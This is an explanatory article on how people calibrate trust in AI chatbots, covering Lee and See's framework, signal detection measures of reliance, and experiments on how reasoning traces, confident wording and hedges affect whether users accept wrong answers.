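# How the tone, speed, fluency and citations of AI answers affect trust when errors go unnoticed

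## What does it mean for trust in an AI system to be calibrated?

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. The idea comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers, and researchers now apply it to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Calibration is hard with chatbots because people mostly ask them about things they don't know. Users therefore often can't judge an answer by its content and have to rely on its tone, its length, how quickly it arrived and whether it cites sources.

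Suppose a woman writing a school newsletter asks a chatbot which telescope took the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Two seconds later she has a clear, confident paragraph crediting the James Webb Space Telescope, with a link to a source. She pastes the claim into the newsletter and moves on. The claim is wrong, because the first such picture dates from 2004 and the Webb telescope launched in 2021. The newsletter and the link are invented, but Google's chatbot Bard did make this error, and *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) uses it as an example of a fluent falsehood.

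The woman's trust is her expectation that the chatbot will give good answers, an attitude researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Her reliance is her act of adopting the answer as her own. Opening the link would have been scrutiny, which means any visible checking or challenging of an answer, whether or not it finds an error. The speed, the assured tone and the link are surface features, properties of the presentation that can change without affecting whether the answer is correct. The same false claim could have arrived slowly, without a link, and with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but".

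The mistake is an undetected error because she neither noticed it nor heard about it from anyone else. An experimenter could have given her ground-truth feedback by telling her the correct answer after she decided, but people seldom get it when they use a chatbot day to day.

Undetected errors are hard to study because the people who missed them can't report them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 chatbot users, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations (plausible but false output). About 18% said they had never encountered one, and 14% were unsure. One respondent had noticed none but could not rule them out. The 18% can't rule them out either, and respondents who had caught some errors may have missed others.

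### Lee and See's account of appropriate trust

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which reviewed research on how people work with machines that act partly on their own. It opens with cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Human-factors researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

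Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which shapes an intention to rely on the machine, which may or may not lead to action. Other factors also affect whether the person relies on the machine. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or may be even more confident in doing the job by hand. The newsletter writer might have doubted the answer and used it anyway because the deadline was in ten minutes.

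Trust and reliance can change independently, so a questionnaire about one is weak evidence about the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Some papers don't distinguish the two terms. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), an economist's survey, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance itself, and *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) defines trust as "calibrated reliance". The second definition oddly implies that nobody can trust a chatbot too much, since all trust is then calibrated, an implication that Lee and See's usage avoids.

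Their account of appropriate trust starts from a simple graph, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Above the line is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. (Ryser and colleagues prefer "undertrust" for chatbots, to draw attention to the opportunities that overly cautious users miss.)

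A person's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be misplaced in particular cases, so Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If one chatbot is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and a user trusts them about equally, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot to fix grammar but distrust it on case law. With high temporal specificity, trust would follow changes in capability as they happen, for instance after an update makes the system better at one task and worse at another. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which sometimes means reducing trust.

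Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is what its designers built it for. People who encounter a machine for the first time have no record of its performance, but they often have a clear statement of its purpose. Lee and See point out that trust can therefore begin as something close to faith.

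In *More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in household robots, Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) divide this history into layers. A person has a general propensity to trust automated technology. Before using a particular system, the person forms an initial level of trust in it from information such as its reputation or a friend's remark. Once use begins, trust changes with experience, and they call this layer dynamic learned trust.

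Initial and learned trust respond to different evidence. Initial trust can be wrong because the advertising was wrong. Learned trust ought to correct it, but it can only respond to performance as the user perceives it. The chatbot failed the newsletter writer, but she experienced its answer as a success. If someone had told her about the 2004 picture, she would have counted the same answer against the chatbot. Lee and See describe a related loop in industrial settings, where people may monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Whether this happens with chatbots is an empirical question that the definitions don't settle.

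### Calibration and discrimination

A user can look perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user accepts 80% of its answers more or less at random, the user's acceptance rate matches the chatbot's accuracy. But out of 100 answers, the user would accept about 64 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, which is 80% of each group.

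A second user also accepts 80 of the 100 answers, but 72 of those are right and only 8 are wrong. This user has some discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones case by case.

| Answer | User's response | Outcome | First user (no discrimination) | Second user (some discrimination) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Accepted | Appropriate reliance | 64 | 72 |
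| Wrong | Accepted | Overreliance | 16 | 8 |
| Right | Rejected | Underreliance | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong | Rejected | Appropriate rejection | 4 | 12 |

The four rows cover every possible outcome when a user either accepts or rejects an answer. An experiment that reports only how often people agreed with the AI combines the first two rows, which hides the difference between these users.

The first user also does worse than someone who accepts every answer, mishandling 32 answers out of 100 rather than 20 if both kinds of mistake count equally. If accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best policy for a user who can't tell them apart is to reject everything. Whatever the relative harm of the two mistakes, either accepting everything or rejecting everything does at least as well as accepting a random 80%. A matching acceptance rate is therefore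 a rather poor goal in itself. A person can hold a perfectly calibrated belief that the system is right about four times in five, and sensibly accept every answer on trivial questions and none on dangerous ones.

Several groups make this separation in different ways. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a signal from noise. From the rates at which people follow correct and incorrect advice, they calculate how well a person tells the two apart and, separately, how inclined the person is to accept advice of any quality. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the probability of following a recommendation from the difficulty of telling situations apart. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also considers the stakes, treating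 overreliance as a standard of acceptance too lenient for what is at risk and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

A person can accept an AI's answer without relying on it. If the newsletter writer had already believed that the Webb telescope took the first picture, her agreement with the chatbot would not be evidence of reliance. Raees and Papangelis stress that agreement may come from an overlap between what the person thought and what the AI recommended. For this reason, most of the experiments they reviewed ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. They adopt a two-part definition of appropriate reliance, in which a person must distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference. Someone who senses that an answer is wrong but uses it anyway meets only the first part.

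### When presentation is a useful cue

It is reasonable to judge answers by their presentation when they come from other people, because it often works. A colleague who names a date at once has probably known it for a while, and one who says "um, 2010?" is probably guessing. Hesitation is a useful sign of error because a weak memory can cause both. People who are caught bluffing also lose standing, which gives most people some reason to sound only as sure as they are.

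Machines can give good cues too. Lee and See quote an operator who used to judge how a furnace was burning by the color of the fire and felt uncomfortable when computerized controls removed that view. The color was a good guide because the burning produced it. But Lee and See also report that trust often depends on interface features with no obvious link to what the system can do. In an online survey they cite, the credibility of websites depended partly on photos of the organization.

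Chatbots have no built-in link between how an answer sounds and whether it is accurate. The language model behind a chatbot writes by predicting likely next words from patterns in a large amount of text. As Carson and colleagues explain, this process produces natural-sounding language whether or not the content is true. A developer can also change the tone of every answer without changing its accuracy. The relationship between a person and a machine also lacks the awareness two people have of how each sees the other. Lee and See give this as one reason not to apply findings about trust between people directly to machines. Tone or hedging may still indicate accuracy in a given chatbot, but someone has to check whether it does.

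A surface feature, such as hedging, is a valid cue when right answers have it at a different rate from wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot hedges on 10 of the same 100 answers, 8 right and 2 wrong. Then 80% of both the hedged and unhedged answers are right, so the hedge is useless as a cue. If it instead hedges on 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones, 90% of the unhedged answers are right, compared with only 40% of the hedged ones. A user who accepts the unhedged answers and rejects the rest then gets the same results as the second user in the table, without knowing anything about the subject.

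Validity is necessary, but the user also has to notice the feature and interpret it correctly. Someone who takes a hedge as a sign of honesty, and so believes hedged answers more, would be misled by a valid cue. The feature also has to track errors on the questions this user asks. Hedging may track errors in arithmetic but not in medicine, and a model update can break a pattern that users have taken months to learn. Irlenbusch applies much the same test to information about AI in general, arguing that it improves calibration only when it helps people do things like distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones or recognize the relevant limits.

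If all of a chatbot's answers are equally fluent, fluency can't help users tell the right ones from the wrong ones, and the same is true of any other feature that every answer shares. Fluency can still change how many answers people accept, perhaps because text that is easy to read also feels more believable. If a user accepts only half the answers of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, a more polished style might raise acceptance to 80%. Calibration would improve in the sense that the acceptance rate would match the chatbot's accuracy, but the user would be no better at spotting the wrong answers.

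## How do experiments compare trust with actual reliability?

Researchers can compare people's trust with a system's reliability only if they know which answers are wrong. Records of everyday chatbot use rarely contain that information, so researchers usually run experiments in which they choose the questions, check the answers beforehand and control what each participant sees. The results depend on these choices and on the measure the researchers use.

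### Design choices

Researchers first decide how often the AI will be right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave each participant AI answers to eight science and math problems, four right and four wrong. Chatbots now do much better than that on most questions, but an accurate system gives researchers few errors to study. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, most participants would have seen no errors.

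Testing people on equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers also keeps a general rise in acceptance from raising their overall scores. Suppose a new format makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, they will accept 8 more right answers in every 100 and 2 more wrong ones, so their score rises by 6 points although they are no better at telling the answers apart. If the AI is right half the time, the gain and the loss cancel. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an overall score can mislead. Explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0% of the time) as with them (37.7%), and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at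 telling right advice from wrong.

Some researchers invent the advice and tell participants that it comes from an AI. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify images with made-up advice whose accuracy started at 90%, fell in steps to 45% and then recovered. This method gives close control over accuracy, but the errors were random, while a real model's errors often follow a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people can learn to identify systematic errors but not random ones, so an experiment with random errors may understate how well people would do with a real system.

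The questions need to be hard, because participants who can solve a problem have little need of the AI's explanation and may ignore it. Palod and colleagues therefore gave high school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering schools. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to check the answer. Some still said they knew the solution. When shown an answer with no explanation, these participants judged the AI correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. An average over both groups therefore mixes people who were checking the answer with people who were guessing.

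Most experiments use a judge-advisor design, which psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant (the judge) answers a question, sees the advisor's recommendation and then answers again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a first answer, to distinguish participants who relied on the advice from those who already agreed with it.

However, asking people for a first answer can change what they do next. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite evidence that people accept wrong advice less often when they must commit to their own judgment first. Chatbot users seldom commit to an answer before asking, and often don't have one, so judge-advisor experiments may underestimate their overreliance. Peters and Scharlau reduced this problem by having people classify the same images without advice in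 a separate session at least a day earlier. This adds some noise, because people can change their minds between sessions for reasons unrelated to the advice.

Some researchers pay participants for correct decisions to give them a reason to judge carefully. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 euro cents for each correct decision on top of a base of €5.83, and Palod and colleagues paid 25 US cents for each correct judgment on top of $3. Such payments also determine how much participants lose by accepting a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. Palod's participants missed out on the same 25 cents either way, but in medicine or law the two mistakes are seldom equally serious. Ventura and colleagues instead paid a bonus for accurate estimates of the AI's quality, so participants had no financial reason to overstate or understate their trust.

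The last choice is whether to tell participants the correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues did so on two practice tasks but not on the 16 that counted. This feedback can teach participants how often the AI fails and perhaps on what, so those who don't get it are closer to ordinary chatbot users. If people learn to trust a system appropriately when someone marks every answer, that is only weak evidence that they would learn to do so in ordinary use.

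### What questionnaires, agreement and clicks miss

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust. Participants typically rate how far they agree, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the AI can be trusted. But behavior can change without a matching change in these ratings. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations raised the rate at which people replaced their own wrong answer with the AI's correct one from 29.6% to 38.9%, while average stated trust barely changed (4.45 without explanations, 4.40 with them). In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, stated trust fell when the advice got worse and stayed down after it improved, although people's performance with the advice returned to its earlier level.

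People's ratings of how much they rely on an AI system partly predict their behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between these ratings and how often people followed the system's advice, which leaves about 82% of the variation in following advice unexplained. It is also unclear how well people can distinguish between different aspects of their trust. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions, and found that they barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. A paper that reports separate effects on these ratings may be measuring one general impression several times.

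Agreement, the share of AI answers that people accept, at least records behavior. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used it to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, although the two are different concepts. Agreement alone can't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately, relied on it too much, or happened to hold the same view. The accuracy of final decisions, which 16 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 experiments report, has a similar limitation, because a participant can score well by knowing the subject and ignoring the AI.

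For numerical questions, researchers can measure how far people move toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the newsletter writer had asked for the year of the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. She guesses 2010, the chatbot answers 2022 and she settles on 2019. She has moved 9 of the 12 years toward the chatbot's answer, so her weight on advice is 0.75. The correct year is 2004, so the advice made her estimate worse, but her weight on advice would be the same if 2022 had been correct. The measure is also undefined when the first estimate already matches the advice.

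Error flagging tests more directly whether people notice errors. Participants read an AI's text and mark the statements they think are wrong. Researchers have to count false alarms as well as catches, because someone who flags every statement will catch every error. Some researchers also ask for a trust rating and identify cases in which a person missed an error and reported high trust. However, being told to look for errors probably makes people more vigilant than they would be when using a chatbot for their own purposes.

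Clicks on sources measure scrutiny without asking people to do anything unusual. But a click doesn't show that the person read the source, or noticed that it failed to support the answer. A lack of clicks isn't clear evidence of trust either, since the person may be busy or already know the answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A format that doubles the number of clicks might therefore be making checking easier or making people suspicious.

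### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure of trust calibration is a subtraction:

calibration gap = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

If people think a chatbot gets 80% of answers right and it actually gets 60% right, the gap is +20 percentage points and they trust it too much. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system for tracking this gap during use. The paper counts a person as overtrusting or undertrusting only when the gap passes a threshold, and recommends a lower threshold where the risks are higher. Trust and accuracy have to be on the same scale to calculate the gap. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't mean that someone expects 71% of the answers to be right, so a researcher who subtracts accuracy from a rating has to assume some conversion between them.

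An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 answers right. A user is 90% sure of 50 answers and 50% sure of the other 50, and in each group 35 are right. Her average confidence is 70%, so the gap is zero, although she was too sure of half the answers and not sure enough of the rest. Expected calibration error picks this up. The researcher asks for a probability that each answer is right, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and computes

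ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right. For this user, each group is off by 20 percentage points and holds half the answers, so the error is 0.20.

Like the gap, expected calibration error doesn't measure discrimination, because someone who put 70% on every answer would score a perfect zero if 70% of the answers were correct. It also needs a lot of data. With only eight answers per person, most confidence groups would hold one or two.

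### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that work with the judge-advisor design. Both exclude every case where the person's first answer matched the AI's.

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

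RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told correct AI advice from incorrect advice would score 1 on each. A low RAIR indicates underreliance, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Researchers need to report both because a change that raises one can lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

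RSR and RAIR are easy to misread, even together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, they switched to the AI's answer in 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong (an RSR of 71.9%) and 29.6% of the cases where it was right (the RAIR). Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the similar switching rates show that people mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. With explanations, the two rates were about 31% and 39%, which suggests a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong, though the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant.

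Signal detection theory makes this comparison directly. Let H be the share of right answers that a person accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity measures how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones, and is zero when they accept both equally often. Bias is negative for people who lean toward accepting answers and positive for people who lean toward rejecting them.

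The first user in the earlier table accepted 80% of both right and wrong answers, which gives a d′ of 0. The second accepted 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.53. In Schemmer and colleagues' data, using the average switching rates as H and F gives a d′ of about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them.

Berger and colleagues applied the same theory to ten datasets. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a bias of +0.63, which means people were weak at telling right answers from wrong ones and reluctant to take the AI's advice. This doesn't show that chatbot users are too skeptical, because the people in these datasets had formed their own view before they disagreed with the AI, and on many of the tasks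 they were fairly good without it.

How far to believe a reported d′ depends partly on how many answers each participant judged. With few answers, observed acceptance rates of 0% or 100% are common, and z is infinite at both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. A participant who accepts all four right answers and rejects all four wrong ones then gets corrected rates of 90% and 10% and a d′ of 2.56, the highest possible score in such a study.

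The other point is that zero bias is not always best. The same paper gives the rule for the best threshold, which in terms of accepting answers works out as follows. A person should accept when the evidence favors "right" over "wrong" by a ratio of more than

(chance of a wrong answer ÷ chance of a right one) × (cost of accepting a wrong answer ÷ cost of rejecting a right one)

A chatbot that is right 80% of the time gives one wrong answer for every four right ones. If accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the two risks balance and the user should lean neither way. If both mistakes do equal harm, the user should lean toward accepting.

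### A worked example: do reasoning traces only persuade?

The experiment by Palod and colleagues shows how much results can depend on the measure. Participants judged whether each of eight AI answers was correct, with 25 people assigned to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the long working-out that the model DeepSeek R1 generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

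Palod and colleagues report the share of all answers that people accepted and the share of right answers that they accepted, which the paper calls recall. The AI was right on exactly half the problems, so the overall rate is the average of the rates for right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted is therefore twice the overall rate minus recall. For the reasoning trace, that is 2 × 64.5 − 76.0 = 53.0%. The last three columns of the table are recalculations of this kind and do not appear in the paper in this form.

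| Condition | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (recalculated) | Sensitivity d′ (recalculated) | Bias c (recalculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53.7% | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 53.0% | 0.63 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 52.4% | 0.31 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 75.0% | 57.0% | 0.50 | −0.43 |
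| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper also reports acceptance rates for wrong answers directly, and these differ from the recalculated rates by at most 1.4 percentage points. Its tables give slightly different rates for right answers too. With the reported rates, the reasoning trace has a narrower lead (0.57, against 0.54 for arguments for and against), but the order of the five conditions stays the same.

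In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points compared with the answer alone, and left acceptance of wrong answers about the same. This doesn't fit their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raise acceptance whether or not the AI is right. Text that only persuaded people would have raised acceptance of both. One-sided explanations fit the description slightly better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 3 points, but they raised acceptance of right ones by 14. Palod and colleagues also write that giving arguments for and against was the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but d′, which measures that ability, is at least as high for traces.

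The results differ on other measures. Overall acceptance alone would suggest that traces and one-sided explanations make people more credulous. It would also suggest that arguments for and against have no effect, since people accepted 57.3% of answers both with those arguments and with the answer alone. The paper also reports the share of correct judgments, which was 60.4% both for traces and for arguments for and against.

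The study's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The introduction says that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but in the results it was highest for the answer alone (47.3%), compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation and 41.9% for the trace. The main text reports no significance tests. False trust also depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the trace condition but the AI were right 90% of the time, false trust would fall from about 41% to 7%.

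Which format is better also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. People who saw arguments for and against accepted about 6 fewer of every 100 wrong answers than people who saw traces, but also about 8 fewer of every 100 right answers. If right and wrong answers are equally common, traces are better unless accepting a wrong answer does at least roughly 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for medical questions, so there is a reasonable case for showing arguments for and against even if traces have the higher d′.

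Some of the paper's results do support the worry it raises. When people found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Feeling that they understood the AI's reasoning was evidently a poor guide to whether its answer was right. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

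The samples are too small to settle most of these comparisons. Each condition produced about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If all the judgments are treated as independent, which is only roughly true because each person made eight, d′ is 0.45 higher with traces than with the answer alone (95% confidence interval about −0.06 to 0.95) and 0.35 higher with arguments for and against (about −0.15 to 0.85). The evidence that traces increase acceptance of right answers is a little firmer, with an interval from 2 to 28 percentage points. For wrong answers, the interval runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of 13, so traces may well persuade people of wrong answers, as Palod and colleagues believe, but their data don't show it. An experiment would need about 100 people per condition to have a good chance of detecting a difference in d′ of 0.35.

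Adding participants would not fix every weakness in the experiment. Four of the eight problems were the same for every participant, and two of those four came with wrong answers, so half of all judgments of wrong answers in each condition concern the same two problems. An unusually convincing or obviously muddled trace for either one could shift the result for the whole condition, and only a wider range of problems would reveal this.

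## Does a confident or friendly tone lead people to accept wrong answers?

A confident or friendly tone probably makes people modestly more likely to accept wrong answers. In studies that change only an answer's tone, people report fewer errors when the wording is confident and seem somewhat readier to accept wrong answers from a friendly chatbot. The evidence is better for confidence than for friendliness. Flattery is harder to study because a chatbot that flatters people usually also agrees with them, which changes the answer's content as well as its tone.

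### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 US workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk one example each of an AI judgment. Each example included an image, a short description of a social situation, the AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Because each person saw only one example, nobody could learn what kind of error to expect from earlier ones.

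The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors. They left some of it error-free and planted one error in each of the rest. The error was either an omission, which removed a step the verdict depended on, a contradiction, which reversed a claim made elsewhere in the reasoning, or a hallucination, which added a plausible detail found in neither the image nor the text. They then set the tone by changing a few words. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones "definitely" and "it is evident that". The three versions were almost the same length, so length can't explain the results.

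Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported one in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with a hallucination, but in only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the clean cases. Treating those as false alarms gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for hallucinations and 0.75 for omissions. A missing step gives readers no false statement to notice, and some may have thought the step too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

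Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The results by tone were as follows.

| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording reduced error reports and left agreement and trust almost unchanged. Error reporting was 9.9 percentage points lower with confident wording than with hedged wording, and 6.5 points lower than with neutral wording. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published margins of error, are about 1 to 19 points for the first difference and −2 to 15 for the second. The second interval includes zero, but the difference between confident and neutral wording is statistically significant in the paper's model, which adjusts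 for the type of error and for differences between scenarios.

These percentages seem to include the clean cases. The rates for the three tones average 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three kinds with planted errors (58%). Part of the drop may therefore be a drop in false alarms. If confident wording made people less likely to report an error whether or not there was one, it changed their bias rather than their discrimination. The drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that people missed more real errors, but comparing d′, a measure of discrimination, across the three tones would give better evidence.

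Average trust was 2.70 for both neutral and confident wording, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect. Park and colleagues interpret the equal ratings to mean that confident wording reduces scrutiny without changing trust. The ratings may also have been too coarse to show a change in trust.

Among people who saw flawed reasoning, average trust was 3.12 for those who missed the error and 1.99 for those who caught it. If confident wording made 10 more people in every 100 miss an error, and each of them trusted the AI 1.13 points more as a result, average trust would rise by about 0.11 points. That is less than the margin of error on each average, which is about 0.18 points, so the flat ratings are weak evidence that tone has no effect on trust.

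As in the newsletter writer's case, people who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as people who saw reasoning without errors (3.23).

The task was moral judgment, which limits how far the results apply to factual questions. A verdict counted as "correct" if it matched the consensus of the people who had labeled the scenarios. Participants had moral views of their own, and the verdict affected their responses far more than the tone did. With clean reasoning, average trust was 4.45 when the verdict matched the label and 1.97 when it didn't, and the share reporting an error rose from 4% to 27%. Someone who asks a chatbot about telescopes may have no opinion to compare with the answer, so tone could matter more for factual questions.

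### Hedges on medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect whether people accept AI answers to factual questions. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. One of these groups saw plain answers, one saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") on half the answers, and one saw impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but it seems like") on half. Everyone could search the internet. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

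Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, the figures were 77.6% and 67.9%, and neither differed significantly from the results for plain answers. But the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other on these measures, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better. One plausible reason they might is that about 21% of the people who saw them attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources.

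Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong must have given the AI's answer. The table uses this to recalculate acceptance rates and d′ from the paper's estimated averages. For the group without AI, it shows how often people's own answers matched the AI's. The estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences mean little.

| Group and answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ (recalculated) |
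| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

In both groups that saw hedges, people accepted hedged answers less often than unhedged ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. They were no better at telling right from wrong among hedged answers than among unhedged ones, as expected when hedges are random. The added wariness is much less useful when the AI is usually right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, adding impersonal hedges to 100 of its answers would make them reject about 9 more right answers and about 3 more wrong ones.

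Hedging looks better in the comparison between groups. Even when answers had no hedge, people in the first-person group accepted 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% in the group that saw only plain answers. Occasional hedges may have reminded them that the AI could be wrong. They also reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, so a random hedge can help by prompting people to check. But even with first-person hedges, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues describe their breakdown by right and wrong answers as exploratory.

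The results for trust depended on which questions the researchers asked. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness, including its ability and integrity, barely differed between plain answers (3.90 out of 5) and answers with first-person hedges (3.86). But willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 with plain answers to 2.91 with first-person hedges.

Agreement fell in the experiment by Kim and colleagues but stayed level in the one by Park and colleagues. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues put the hedge at the start of the answer, in place of a flat "Yes" or "No", while Park and colleagues spread theirs through the reasoning. The subject may also matter, because doubtful readers can look up answers to medical questions more easily than to moral ones.

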